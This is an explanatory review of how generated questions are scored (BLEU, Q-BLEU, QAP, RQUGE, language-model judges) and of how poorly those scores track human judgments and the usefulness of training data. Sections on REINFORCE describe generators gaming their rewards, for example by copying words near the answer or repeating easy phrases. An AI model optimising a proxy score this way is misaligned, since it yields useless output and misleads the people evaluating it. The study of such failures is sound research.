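# Question-generation scores and the usefulness of generated data: when gains on proxy metrics do not carry over

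## What is question generation, and how can generated questions be judged?

Question generation (QG) is the task of producing a question from a passage, usually with the intended answer marked in the passage. The earliest systems used hand-written grammatical rules to turn statements into questions. Later systems are neural networks that learn from questions people have written. Much of the interest in QG comes from question answering (QA), in which a model receives a passage and a question and has to find the answer. QA models need many example questions to learn from, and having people write them is slow and costs money, so a program that wrote good questions would be valuable.

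Researchers usually judge such a program, the generator, by automatic scores, such as how closely the wording of a generated question matches one that a person wrote about the same answer. These scores can rise clearly while a QA model trained on the generated questions hardly improves. In *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, Zhang and Bansal (2019) reported a training method that produced statistically significant gains on all six automatic scores they tracked. Yet a QA model trained on the resulting questions did less than one percentage point better than a model trained on the old generator's questions. With a stronger generator, the same method brought a gain of nearly two points, so the mismatch does not always occur.

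### One passage, one answer, one question

A question generator takes a passage and an answer, which is a run of words in the passage, and writes a question that the answer fits. It learns P(question | passage, answer). A question-answering (QA) model learns the reverse, P(answer | passage, question), so researchers often describe the two tasks as duals.

Zhang and Bansal give an example of a faulty generated question. The source passage says that some Enlightenment philosophers, such as John Locke, advocated the separation of powers, while others, such as Thomas Hobbes, strongly opposed it. The marked answer is "John Locke". The human question was "who was an advocate of separation of powers?", but their baseline generator wrote "who opposed the principle of enlightenment?"

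The generated question is fluent, correctly begins with "who", and takes its vocabulary from the passage. But it nearly reverses the meaning, because the opponent in the passage is Hobbes, and the passage contains no "principle of enlightenment" to oppose. Zhang and Bansal call this semantic drift. They suspect it happens because generators learn by predicting the human question one word at a time, which produces text that sounds like a question but is only loosely tied to the passage. Their improved generator wrote "who advocated the principle in the age of enlightenment?", and Locke is a correct answer to that question.

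The drifted question is harmful as training data. Paired with "John Locke", it makes a QA model more likely to name an advocate when asked for an opponent. Counting shared words would not detect the problem, because the wrong question and the right one each share two words with the human question, "who" and "of". Only a measure that compares word stems would count "advocated" as a match.

Some departures from the human question are harmless. For a passage on Tibetan history with the marked answer "1518", the human annotator asked when the Gelug school gained the right to conduct the new year's prayer, and a generator asked in what year a certain ruler took over Lhasa. In the passage, Lhasa was captured in 1518 and the prayer rights came afterwards, so the generated question fits the answer at least as well as the human one. Other departures are plain mistakes. From a sentence saying that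 Vietnam's narrowest point is in Quảng Bình province, the same generator produced "in what province is vietnam located?" A useful score would have to distinguish harmless differences from mistakes, and distance from the human wording does not do that.

### SQuAD, exact match and F1

The usual source of passages, answers and human questions is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and write up to five questions on each paragraph. The researchers asked workers to use their own words, and disabled copying and pasting on the web page to encourage this. For each question, the worker highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it, known as the answer span. For example, one worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted the word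 "gravity". The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs.

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD for question answering. Question-generation researchers reverse the task, using the paragraph and the answer span as the input and the human-written question as the target. The official test questions are not public, so *Learning to Ask* (Du, Shao and Cardie, 2017) set aside a tenth of the training articles for testing generators, and many later papers used its version of the data.

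When researchers use the dataset in reverse, to generate questions from passages and answers, they have only one human-written reference question to compare with each generated question. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two further answers from other workers for each development and test question, so that a QA model gets credit for matching any of them, but nobody collected further questions. A generator that asks something equally sensible in other words therefore has no other reference to match.

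Two scores measure how well a QA model does, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the predicted words that appear in the accepted answer, with recall R, the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the prediction:

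F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without "the", the accepted answer has four words. Both predicted words are among them, so P = 1, and they make up half of the four, so R = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. If another worker had given "monsoon trough", both scores would be 1, because each score is the highest over all accepted answers. The final figures are averages over questions. A test consisting of this question and one answered perfectly would give an EM of 50% and an F1 of 83%.

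The monsoon answers come from two crowdworkers who actually disagreed. When human answers were compared with each other in the same way, people scored only 77.0% exact match (EM) and 86.8% F1 on the test questions, mostly because they chose different boundaries for the same answer. Small differences between QA models are therefore best judged on both scores, because a model can improve its EM just by learning where annotators tend to end their answers.

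### What people use generated questions for

Whether a generated question is useful depends on its purpose. The most important use here is as training data. Researchers train a QA model, called the student model, on generated questions, alone or together with human-written ones, hoping that it will answer human-written questions better.

Teachers want questions for quizzes and exams. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, had OpenAI's o3-mini model write multiple-choice questions from each course's own materials, with a second use of the model to criticise them and feed the verdicts back into the next attempt. In 71 American college classes, 1,208 students sat the resulting exams. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered questions that experts had written for a standardised exam. The researchers then fitted a standard model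 from educational testing, in which a student of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the question's difficulty and α its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. On average, the AI-written questions were more discriminating and somewhat easier than the expert ones. The study did not randomly assign classes to the two kinds of exam, and the expert questions covered statistics only, so the result supports little beyond the claim that the two kinds of question are comparable.

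Generated questions also serve as tests for AI systems. *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) released 895 questions that a language model had written from web pages. The organisers of a 2025 competition had used these questions to rank systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Carmel and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the entrants' answers, using the same formula that is used for students. A question that every entrant gets right adds nothing to a ranking, but it may still be a good example for a student model to learn from. It is therefore hard to give a question a single quality score that is independent of its use.

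### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides the ways of judging synthetic data into two kinds. Intrinsic evaluation examines the generated text itself for correctness, variety and repetition of material from known tests. Extrinsic evaluation examines the results of using the text, which for training data means training a model on it and testing that model on real data held back for testing.

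In question generation, comparing a generated question with the reference question is an intrinsic test. Checking whether an existing QA model can answer the generated question is also intrinsic, because it doesn't involve training a model on that question. The extrinsic test is to train a new QA model on the generated questions and measure its EM and F1 on human-written ones. Zhang and Bansal named this procedure QA-based evaluation.

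In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues call extrinsic evaluation the most direct measure of usefulness and describe intrinsic metrics as "only proxies for usefulness", meaning measurable stand-ins for it. Data can pass checks of correctness and variety and still fail to help the model trained on it, or even harm it. But extrinsic evaluation also requires the most resources, because it gives no result until a full training run has finished and every change to the generator requires another run. It is also a poor way to decide whether to keep a particular question.

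Researchers commonly score generated questions by their overlap with reference questions, largely because this is inexpensive. SQuAD supplies a reference question for every answer, so scoring a generator against it requires neither annotators nor a training run. Software was also already available. Du, Shao and Cardie scored their early neural generator with a package that other researchers had written for image captions, which computes the text-overlap measures BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE. They also asked people to rate the questions, but only on a sample of 100. Extrinsic results are harder to compare across papers because they depend on the student model and on how much generated data it sees.

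Amidei et al. (2018), in *Evaluation methodologies in Automatic Question Generation 2013-2018*, surveyed 37 papers and found such a wide variety of intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation methods that they could not reliably compare the systems. Overlap scores gave researchers a common measure, and *QGEval* (2024), a benchmark for question-generation metrics, described automatic evaluation in the field as still dominated by comparison with references. *Automated Domain Question Mapping (DQM) with Educational Learning Materials* (January 2026) scores its generated questions with BLEU, ROUGE and two learned measures of similarity.

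Other kinds of text generation show the same preference. Of the 102 papers in the survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) that evaluated a system, 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human judges. Isley and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers on writing test questions with language models. Most of the papers had not measured how well the questions worked as tests. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) predicts that most evaluations in 2036 will still rely on simpler and cheaper techniques, though it expresses the hope that studies of real-world impact will be much more common by then. As an example of what the simpler techniques can miss, it reports that language models do well on health queries when they receive a written scenario or talk to a simulated patient, but much worse when they talk to real people, who often explain themselves in a confused way.

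If a score takes little enough compute to calculate for every question, researchers can use it to rank finished generators and also train a generator to raise it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target.

### From one dataset to trillions of tokens

The first experiments to compare automatic scores with usefulness were small by present standards. Zhang and Bansal built their generator from two-layer recurrent networks, which language models have since replaced, and trained their QA models on at most about 1.3 million questions.

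Language models now write far more training data for other language models than they used to, and question-answer pairs are a standard format. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than eight trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic training text for a single model. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web documents, in part by turning pages into questions and answers.

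Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many methods of such rewriting and judged each one extrinsically. For every variant, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, by default half synthetic and half ordinary web text, and averaged its results over twelve benchmarks, including a later version of SQuAD. Rewriting pages as varied question-answer pairs gave an average of 14.58, against 13.77 for the best ordinary web dataset they tried. Each score required a training run on 64 high-end graphics processors, which few research groups could afford for every change to a prompt.

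Inspecting generated text takes less work than training models on it, but in this study it would have favored the less useful data. Niklaus and colleagues used two generators of equal size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, to rewrite web pages as mathematical problems with worked solutions, and inspected a sample of 1,000 outputs. Every text from Qwen 3 contained the problem and solution that the prompt required, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Yet across the four formats that the researchers had designed, student models trained on SmolLM2's data averaged 16.55, and those trained on Qwen 3's averaged 14.49.

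## What do automatic question scores measure, and do they agree with people?

Automatic scores for generated questions are either reference-based or reference-free. Reference-based scores compare a generated question with the one a person wrote for the same answer. Reference-free scores use the passage and the intended answer, usually by having a model answer the question or rate it. People's ratings of individual questions agree only weakly with reference-based scores. The ratings agree more with the better reference-free scores, but how much depends heavily on which quality people rate and how many bad questions the sample contains.

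### BLEU-4, worked by hand

BLEU is the most common score. As *QAScore* (2022) recounts, it comes from machine translation. It counts runs of words that the generated text shares with the reference. For each length n from one to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the generated question's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP, which stops a generator from scoring well with a few safe words:

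BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the generated question is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated question.

Zhang and Bansal give an example about student newspapers. According to the passage, a liberal paper called Common Sense appeared in 1987, when some students thought another paper, the Observer, had begun to show a conservative bias. The intended answer is "1987". The human question was "in what year did the student paper common sense begin publication?" and a generator wrote "in what year did common sense begin publication?"

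Counting the question mark as a word, the generated question has nine words and the reference has twelve. All nine words occur in the reference, so p₁ is 9/9. Seven of the eight word pairs match (the exception is "did common"), as do five of the seven three-word runs and three of the six four-word runs. The product of the four fractions is 0.3125, and its fourth root is 0.748. Multiplying this root by the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 12/9) or 0.717, gives a BLEU-4 of about 0.54.

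Zhang and Bansal report 56.29 out of 100. The difference comes from smoothing, since adding one to the numerator and denominator of the fractions for two-, three- and four-word runs gives exactly 56.29. Programs smooth because a question that shares no four-word run with its reference would otherwise score zero, even if it shares shorter runs. Programs also differ in how they split text into words, and many add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. A gap of two or three points between papers can therefore come from the software alone.

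Another question that fits the answer "1987" is "when did the observer begin to show a conservative bias?" The date is right, though a strict reader might object that only some students believed this. The question shares "did", "the", "begin" and the question mark with the reference, but only one pair of adjacent words, "did the". Its BLEU-4 is 15.03 with smoothing and zero without.

The table gives Zhang and Bansal's scores for these two questions and for two others about a university that first offered a master of arts in 1854. The human-written question about the university was "in what year was a master of arts course first offered?"

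| Generated question | BLEU-4 | Q-BLEU1 | QPP | QAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in what year did common sense begin publication? | 56.29 | 85.77 | 92.28 | 93.94 |
| when did the observer begin to show a conservative bias? | 15.03 | 21.11 | 13.44 | 77.15 |
| in what year did the university first offer a master of arts? | 37.30 | 79.39 | 49.71 | 34.09 |
| when did the university begin offering a master of arts? | 29.58 | 47.50 | 46.12 | 18.18 |

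### Other comparisons with the reference

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both questions contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines precision and recall as F1 does. For the Common Sense question, the sequence is all nine of its words, so precision is 1, recall is 9/12 and the score is 0.86. The Observer question scores 0.35. METEOR also accepts matching stems, synonyms and paraphrases, weights content and function words differently, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, so related words can partly match.

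None of these scores uses the passage, and most treat a missing name much like any other missing word. *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018) gives an example in which the reference question is "Who was the director of Titanic?" On a three-word version of BLEU, the useless question "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9, while the clumsy "director of Titanic?", which most people could answer, scores 36.8.

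Their remedy, Q-BLEU, sorts words into named entities, other content words, question words and function words. For each type i, let mᵢ be the number of matching words, gᵢ the number in the generated question, rᵢ the number in the reference, and wᵢ a weight. Then:

P = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / gᵢ and R = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / rᵢ

The answerability score combines P and R in the same way as F1, and Q-BLEU is a weighted average of that score and BLEU:

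Q-BLEU = δ × Answerability + (1 − δ) × BLEU

Nema and Khapra chose the weights and δ to fit human ratings. For the SQuAD version based on single-word BLEU (Q-BLEU1), the weights were 0.41 for named entities, 0.36 for other content words, 0.20 for question words and 0.03 for function words, and δ was 0.66.

To get the ratings, they took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, damaged them by dropping words or changing the question word, and asked people how answerable the results were. They measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. On SQuAD, BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings at 0.065 and its Q-BLEU counterpart at 0.233, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.823. On questions about a film database, Q-BLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.826. The formula can still be badly wrong. It gave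 0.84 to "When did begin working for the Continental Edison Company?", which is missing only the word "Tesla", while people gave the question 0.10.

The raters did not see the passages, because in a pilot they had filled in missing words from the source and marked broken questions as answerable. A QA model for SQuAD does have the passage, and Nema and Khapra found that this matters when they trained models on the damaged questions and tested them on intact ones. On SQuAD, dropping named entities gave the lowest Q-BLEU of the four kinds of damage, 56.0, but the highest F1, 73.8, compared with 76.5 for undamaged data. Changing the question word kept BLEU at 80.1 but lowered F1 to 69.0. Dropping function words cut BLEU to 24.2, but F1 was higher, at 70.4. On the film database, where models have no passage from which to recover missing information, Q-BLEU ranked the four kinds of damage correctly.

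### Scores that come from trained models

Question paraphrasing probability (QPP) is a classifier's probability that the generated question and the reference are paraphrases. Zhang and Bansal trained the classifier on pairs of questions from Quora. The two master of arts questions have almost the same QPP score, although their Q-BLEU scores are 32 points apart. But QPP still depends on the reference, and the Observer question scores only 13.44 because it is about a different fact and so is not a paraphrase of the reference.

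Question answering probability (QAP) doesn't use a reference question. It is the probability that a trained QA model gives to the intended answer after reading the passage and the generated question. The Observer question scores 77.15. A valid question can score badly if the model spreads its probability over several answers. This may be why both master of arts questions score badly, since the passage mentions the "1854–1855 academic year" and the model could be splitting its probability between "1854" and the longer span. QAP can also be high for a bad question that copies the words around the answer, because the copied words make the answer easy to locate. Zhang and Bansal warn that a generator trained to raise QAP can learn to do this.

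*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) scores a question by having a QA model write out an answer to it. A second model, trained on human ratings of answers, compares that answer with the intended one and returns a score from 1 to 5. In the paper's example, a passage says that Warsaw has some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe and is home to a children's health institute. Changing "East" to "West" in the human-written question leaves BLEU at 0.80 and BERTScore at 0.96, while RQUGE, rescaled to 0–1, falls to 0. Asking where the children's institute is located gives a BLEU of 0.07 and a RQUGE of 1.

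They also mixed paraphrases of SQuAD questions with corrupted versions, and measured how often a random paraphrase outscored a random corruption. Chance is 0.5. RQUGE achieved 0.715 and BLEU-4 only 0.239, since inserting "not" changes fewer words than rephrasing does. RQUGE did worse than chance, at 0.371, when the corruption was a pronoun of the wrong gender, which a QA model can ignore. RQUGE also lowers the score of a valid question when the QA model fails to answer it, so a hard question can score like a bad one.

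A language-model judge receives the passage, the answer, the question and a description of the quality to be rated, and returns a rating, often after writing out its reasoning. It can rate any quality someone can describe. But like the other scores in this section, it normally rates one question at a time, so a thousand near-copies of a good question would all score well.

### Agreement with human ratings

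*QGEval* tested 15 automatic scores on 3,000 questions from 200 passages and 15 systems, counting the human references as one system. Three annotators rated each question from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions: fluency, clarity, conciseness, relevance, consistency with the passage, answerability, and answer consistency, meaning whether the intended answer answers the question. BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.080 with the human ratings of answerability. RQUGE had a correlation of 0.211 for answerability and 0.561 for answer consistency, which it was built to measure. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of answerability on 450 of the questions. GPT-4 with written reasoning did best, with a correlation of 0.356, compared with 0.250 for RQUGE on the same questions.

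These correlations are low partly because the annotators found little to criticise. The average rating was 2.79 for answerability and 2.99 for relevance, out of 3. When nearly every question has the same rating, the few bad ones have to produce the whole correlation, while a score goes on varying among the good ones for other reasons. Suppose that people call each question good or bad, that a share b are bad, and that a score is on average one standard deviation higher for good questions than for bad ones. The correlation is then

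√(b(1 − b)) / √(1 + b(1 − b))

The correlation between an automatic score and human ratings can fall from 0.45 when half the questions are bad to 0.21 when 5% are bad, even if the score separates good from bad equally well in both cases. But near-ceiling ratings alone do not explain BLEU's low correlation with human ratings of answer consistency, which was 0.162, because RQUGE reached 0.561 on the same questions and ratings.

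*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran newer judges on the *QGEval* questions. It also trained a small classifier to label the errors in a question, such as a factual mistake or a mismatch with the answer, and added the labels to the judge's prompt.

| Score or judge | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.080 | 0.162 |
| METEOR | 0.131 | 0.253 |
| BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.231 |
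| RQUGE | 0.211 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.372 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.325 | 0.512 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.398 | 0.432 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with named errors | 0.460 | 0.533 |

RQUGE, from 2022, still had the highest correlation with answer consistency. The results also depend heavily on the test set. Qwen3's correlation with answerability was 0.372 here and 0.677 on another collection of rated questions. GPT-4o was right 84.9% of the time when sorting SQuAD 2.0 questions into answerable and unanswerable ones.

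The results for bad questions are more worrying for anyone choosing training data. Llama 3 gave full marks to 83.7% of the questions that people rated 2 or lower for answerability, and to 93.5% of those they rated 2 or lower for answer consistency. Naming the errors still left these rates at 71.7% and 81.3%. Fu and colleagues report these rates only for Llama 3, the weakest of their judges on average.

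Later models probably do better, but the evidence on questions is limited. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses of language models, the judge Qwen3.6 agreed with expert ratings about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Its Cohen's kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the rated texts included several kinds of teaching response, so the figure does not isolate question writing. *ChemExplain* (2026) had experts and a model rate the same 600 chemistry questions. The experts gave an average of 4.53 out of 5 and passed every question, so the sample could not show whether the model would catch a bad one. *From Answers to Questions* (2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked question generators exactly as experts did on most dimensions, but it compared only three generators, which can be ranked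 in only six ways.

Model judges may also share preferences that people don't have. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini judge gave Gemini's multiple-choice questions an average of 4.89 out of 5, and questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, 4.80. An OpenAI judge also scored the machine-written questions slightly higher. The differences are small, and the machine-written questions may simply have been good. But *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) found that two models agreed with each other more than with human judges on whether a question tested a given learning objective. If models make the same mistakes, adding a second model as a judge will not remove them.

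### Fresh human questions

Correlations with human ratings are open to the objection that the raters were lenient or careless. Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, avoided this by repeating the original crowdworkers' task. They had new annotators write a question from the passage and answer in each of 748 SQuAD test examples, then scored it against the original question. Under a sound metric, these human questions should score at least as high as a model's.

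The new human questions got a BLEU-4 of 12.78, while questions from BART-base, a small language model trained on SQuAD, got 19.53. The model had learned how SQuAD's annotators tend to phrase questions, and the new annotators had not. When the new annotators wrote another question using words that the original annotator had taken from the passage, their BLEU-4 rose to 27.43. BART-base also scored higher than the new human questions on BERTScore, 92.13 to 91.52.

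Nguyen and colleagues added deliberately flawed candidates for 96 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two passages. One set consisted of statements, rather than questions, that reused the reference question's vocabulary. All five reference-based scores they tried were higher for these statements than for newly written human questions; the ROUGE-L averages were 0.40 and 0.34. RQUGE gave the statements low scores. However, it gave higher scores to questions that needed only one passage (0.84) than to the human questions that needed both (0.77), probably because its QA model could answer the simpler ones more easily.

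Their own score, NACo, uses a language model to check whether the text is a natural question, answer it step by step, and count the steps. It combines naturalness, the F1 of the model's answer, and how closely the number of steps matches what is typical of the dataset. On HotpotQA, with GPT-4o as the language model, NACo's correlation with overall human ratings was 0.80, against 0.57 for RQUGE and 0.25 for BLEU. The comparison favours NACo because people rated naturalness, answerability and complexity, the same three things it measures. The researchers also showed people pairs of questions that NACo and another score ranked differently. People's choices matched NACo's ranking in 15 of 20 pairs when the other score was RQUGE, but in only 12 of 20 when it was BERTScore, which is close to an even split.

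### Would a teacher or a fact-checker use the question?

In *Quiz Design Task* (Laban, Wu and colleagues, 2022), ten teachers built reading quizzes by choosing an answer from a text and then accepting or rejecting questions from seven generators, instead of rating them. Across 3,164 questions, the acceptance rate ranged from 33.4% for the weakest generator to 68.4% for the strongest, MixQG.

BLEU correlated with teachers' acceptance at only 0.201 for individual questions, but at 0.724 when the researchers compared the averages of the seven generators, because averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of the noise. BLEU can therefore separate poor generators from decent ones, but it is little help in deciding which questions to keep. Even for comparing generators, it stops being informative near the top. MixQG scored 33.5 and another model, ProphetNet, scored 33.3, although teachers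 accepted 68.4% of MixQG's questions and 53.5% of ProphetNet's. Some teachers rejected ProphetNet's questions because they were all in lower case. When Laban and colleagues scored accepted questions for the same answer against each other, the average BLEU was 33.9. A generator that has reached that level can hardly raise its score except by imitating the reference's wording.

The teachers agreed with each other only moderately, with a correlation of 0.47, and no students took the quizzes. Later results are more favourable to generated questions. *How Teachers Can Use Large Language Models and Bloom's Taxonomy* (Elkins, Kochmar and colleagues, 2024) found that teachers preferred writing quizzes when they had generated questions to draw on, and that these quizzes were no worse than those written without them. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026),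 eight teachers rated 86.5% of 446 generated exercises as good. A panel of language-model judges had already filtered the exercises, and this filter normally discards about 36% of candidates.

Usefulness seems to be harder for a model to judge than answerability. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) studied questions meant to expose weaknesses in an argument. If someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr. Smith says so, a useful question is whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 such questions, calling 61% useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. A question is unhelpful if it is valid but unlikely to challenge the argument, and invalid if, for example, it only tests reading comprehension. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54.

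The researchers then gave the labelling guidelines to three language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them to label new questions. No model's agreement with people exceeded 0.1, and changing the prompt, adding worked examples and further training hardly helped. Having Claude find a human-checked question that asked for the same information and copy its label worked better, with a kappa of 0.41. Using a simple measure of sentence similarity to find the matching question gave 0.48. Comparing questions with references worked better than judging them directly in this study, but Calvo Figueras and Agerri had an average of about 69 references for each text, including questions labelled as bad. SQuAD has only one reference for each answer and no labelled bad questions.

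## What happens when a generator is trained to raise its score?

### The limits of imitation

A question generator normally starts by learning to imitate questions written by people. During training, it receives the passage, the answer and the first few words of the human question, and predicts the next word. Training then adjusts its probabilities to make the human word more likely. This is called teacher forcing, because each prediction continues from the human words even when the generator would have written something else.

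When the generator is in use, it has to continue from its own words. One odd word near the start of a question leaves it continuing from text unlike any it was trained on, and further mistakes tend to follow. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

Having only one reference question per answer makes the problem worse. Training a generator to imitate that question raises its probability and lowers the probability of all others, including good ones. On the student-newspaper passage, for example, the generator becomes less likely to produce the valid question about the Observer.

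Training on a score for complete questions seems to avoid both problems. The generator writes the whole question from its own words, and any question with a high score counts as a success. But neural networks learn by following derivatives, and a score such as BLEU has no useful derivative because a tiny change in the network usually leaves the written question, and therefore its score, unchanged. Reinforcement learning gets around this by adjusting each question's probability according to its score.

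### One step of REINFORCE

The usual algorithm in early work on question generation was REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. Zhang and Bansal used a version with four steps:

1. The generator samples a question qˢ, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The chosen score, now called the reward, gives this question a number r(qˢ).
3. The generator also writes its greedy question qᵍ, taking the most probable word each time, and the program subtracts the reward of that question.
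4. If the difference is positive, the program makes the sampled question more probable. If it is negative, the program makes the question less probable.

In symbols, the gradient of the loss is

∇L_RL = −(r(qˢ) − r(qᵍ)) ∇log p(qˢ)

and training moves the network's parameters in the opposite direction. The subtracted reward is the baseline. It leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but makes them less noisy. This version is called self-critical because the generator's own greedy output sets the standard. Since log p(qˢ) is a sum over the words of the question, every word gets the same credit or blame, including words that had nothing to do with the score.

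Suppose a generator can write only three questions about the John Locke passage. The numbers in this example are invented. The drifted question has the highest probability, so it is the greedy one.

| Question | Reward | Probability before | After sampling the human question | After sampling the copying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who was an advocate of separation of powers? (human) | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
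| who opposed the principle of enlightenment? (drifted) | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| who such as john locke? (copying) | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

If the generator samples the human question, the difference in reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network computes each question's probability from a raw number called a logit. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice, the update raises the human question's logit by 0.4 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.28. It lowers the other two questions' logits by 0.4 times their probabilities, or 0.20 and 0.08. Converting the logits back into probabilities gives the fourth column.

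### Copying, and how imitation restrains it

If the generator samples the copying question instead, the difference is 0.6, so the update is larger. The probability of this useless question rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and the human question becomes less likely.

This is how training on QAP can go wrong, since copied words make the answer easy to locate. Zhang and Bansal found that training on rewards alone also made the output hard to read, so they kept imitation as part of the loss:

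L = γL_RL + (1 − γ)L_ML

Here L_ML is the imitation loss, −log p(human question), and γ sets the balance. They first trained the generator by imitation alone until it stopped improving, then switched to this mixed loss with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The best values of γ on their development data were 0.99 for QPP (the paraphrase score) and 0.97 for QAP. They attribute the lower value for QAP to the risk of copying.

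A weight of 0.03 on imitation looks negligible, but the imitation loss grows without limit as the probability of the human question approaches zero, while a QAP reward can never exceed 1. Suppose that only the human and copying questions from the table are left. The mixed loss is then lowest when the human question has probability

p = (1 − γ) / (γ × (0.9 − 0.7))

This is about 5% when γ is 0.99 and 15% when it is 0.97, and it would be zero without the imitation term. Even at 0.97 the copying question dominates in this example, so the imitation term limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. In the actual experiment, the balance was good enough that human raters slightly preferred the generator trained on both rewards, by 160 votes to 131.

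### When people rated the results

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, got a worse outcome. Earlier researchers had used scores from a QA model and a language model as rewards for training generators, but had not asked people whether the questions improved. Hosking and Riedel first trained a similar generator by imitation, reaching a BLEU-4 of 13.5 on SQuAD, and then continued training it with REINFORCE.

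They tried three kinds of reward. The first was the F1 score of a QA model's answer to the generated question. The second was higher for questions with low perplexity, meaning that a language model predicted their words easily. The third came from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a person wrote the question. In some runs the discriminator stayed fixed, and in others it continued training alongside the generator.

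The rewards mostly rose as intended. Training on the QA reward alone raised the QA model's F1 by 3.9 points, but it also raised perplexity by 226, a sign that the text had stopped resembling normal questions. Training against the adapting discriminator raised the share of questions that fooled it by 10.8 points. BLEU fell in every run, but that alone is weak evidence that the questions got worse, since a generator that explores other valid questions would also score lower.

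Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer.

| Source of the questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained by imitation only | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| With QA and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| With both, plus the adapting discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

One passage traces the beliefs of the United Methodist Church to "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)" and several others. The intended answer is the two Wesleys. Before reinforcement learning, the generator produced "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders?", which was already a poor question. After training on the QA reward, it produced "who in anglicans ?", which is barely a question but contains the word next to the answer. The generator trained on the language-model reward kept repeating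 the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders", because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Training on both rewards produced "who are the writings of the church 's founders?"

Hosking and Riedel also kept the imitation objective during this stage, so keeping it isn't enough to prevent such failures. They also used a different reward, F1, which depends only on the answer that the QA model finally chooses, whereas QAP is a probability and can reflect small improvements. These differences may help explain why Zhang and Bansal did better, but neither team varied them one at a time.

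Over all the rated questions, the QA reward correlated with human ratings of relevance (0.439), and the language-model reward correlated with ratings of fluency (0.355). But most of that agreement came from the worst questions. Both rewards predicted well whether a question would get the lowest human rating, but did little to separate mediocre questions from good ones. Once training has moved a generator away from the lowest scores, a further rise in score is weak evidence that its questions have improved.

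The raters saw no questions from the generators trained on a single reward, so the experiment shows that the combinations of rewards failed, but not how much of the fall in ratings each reward caused.

### Why one reward helped and another did harm

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, trained a generator on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions. The generator received a passage without a marked answer. They trained it with rewards for fluency, relevance, and answerability, separately and in combination.

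The fluency reward was again based on perplexity. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish human-written questions from corrupted ones. Xie and colleagues made the corrupted questions by taking a question from another passage, inserting a name that did not occur in the passage, or swapping in the wrong name from the same passage.

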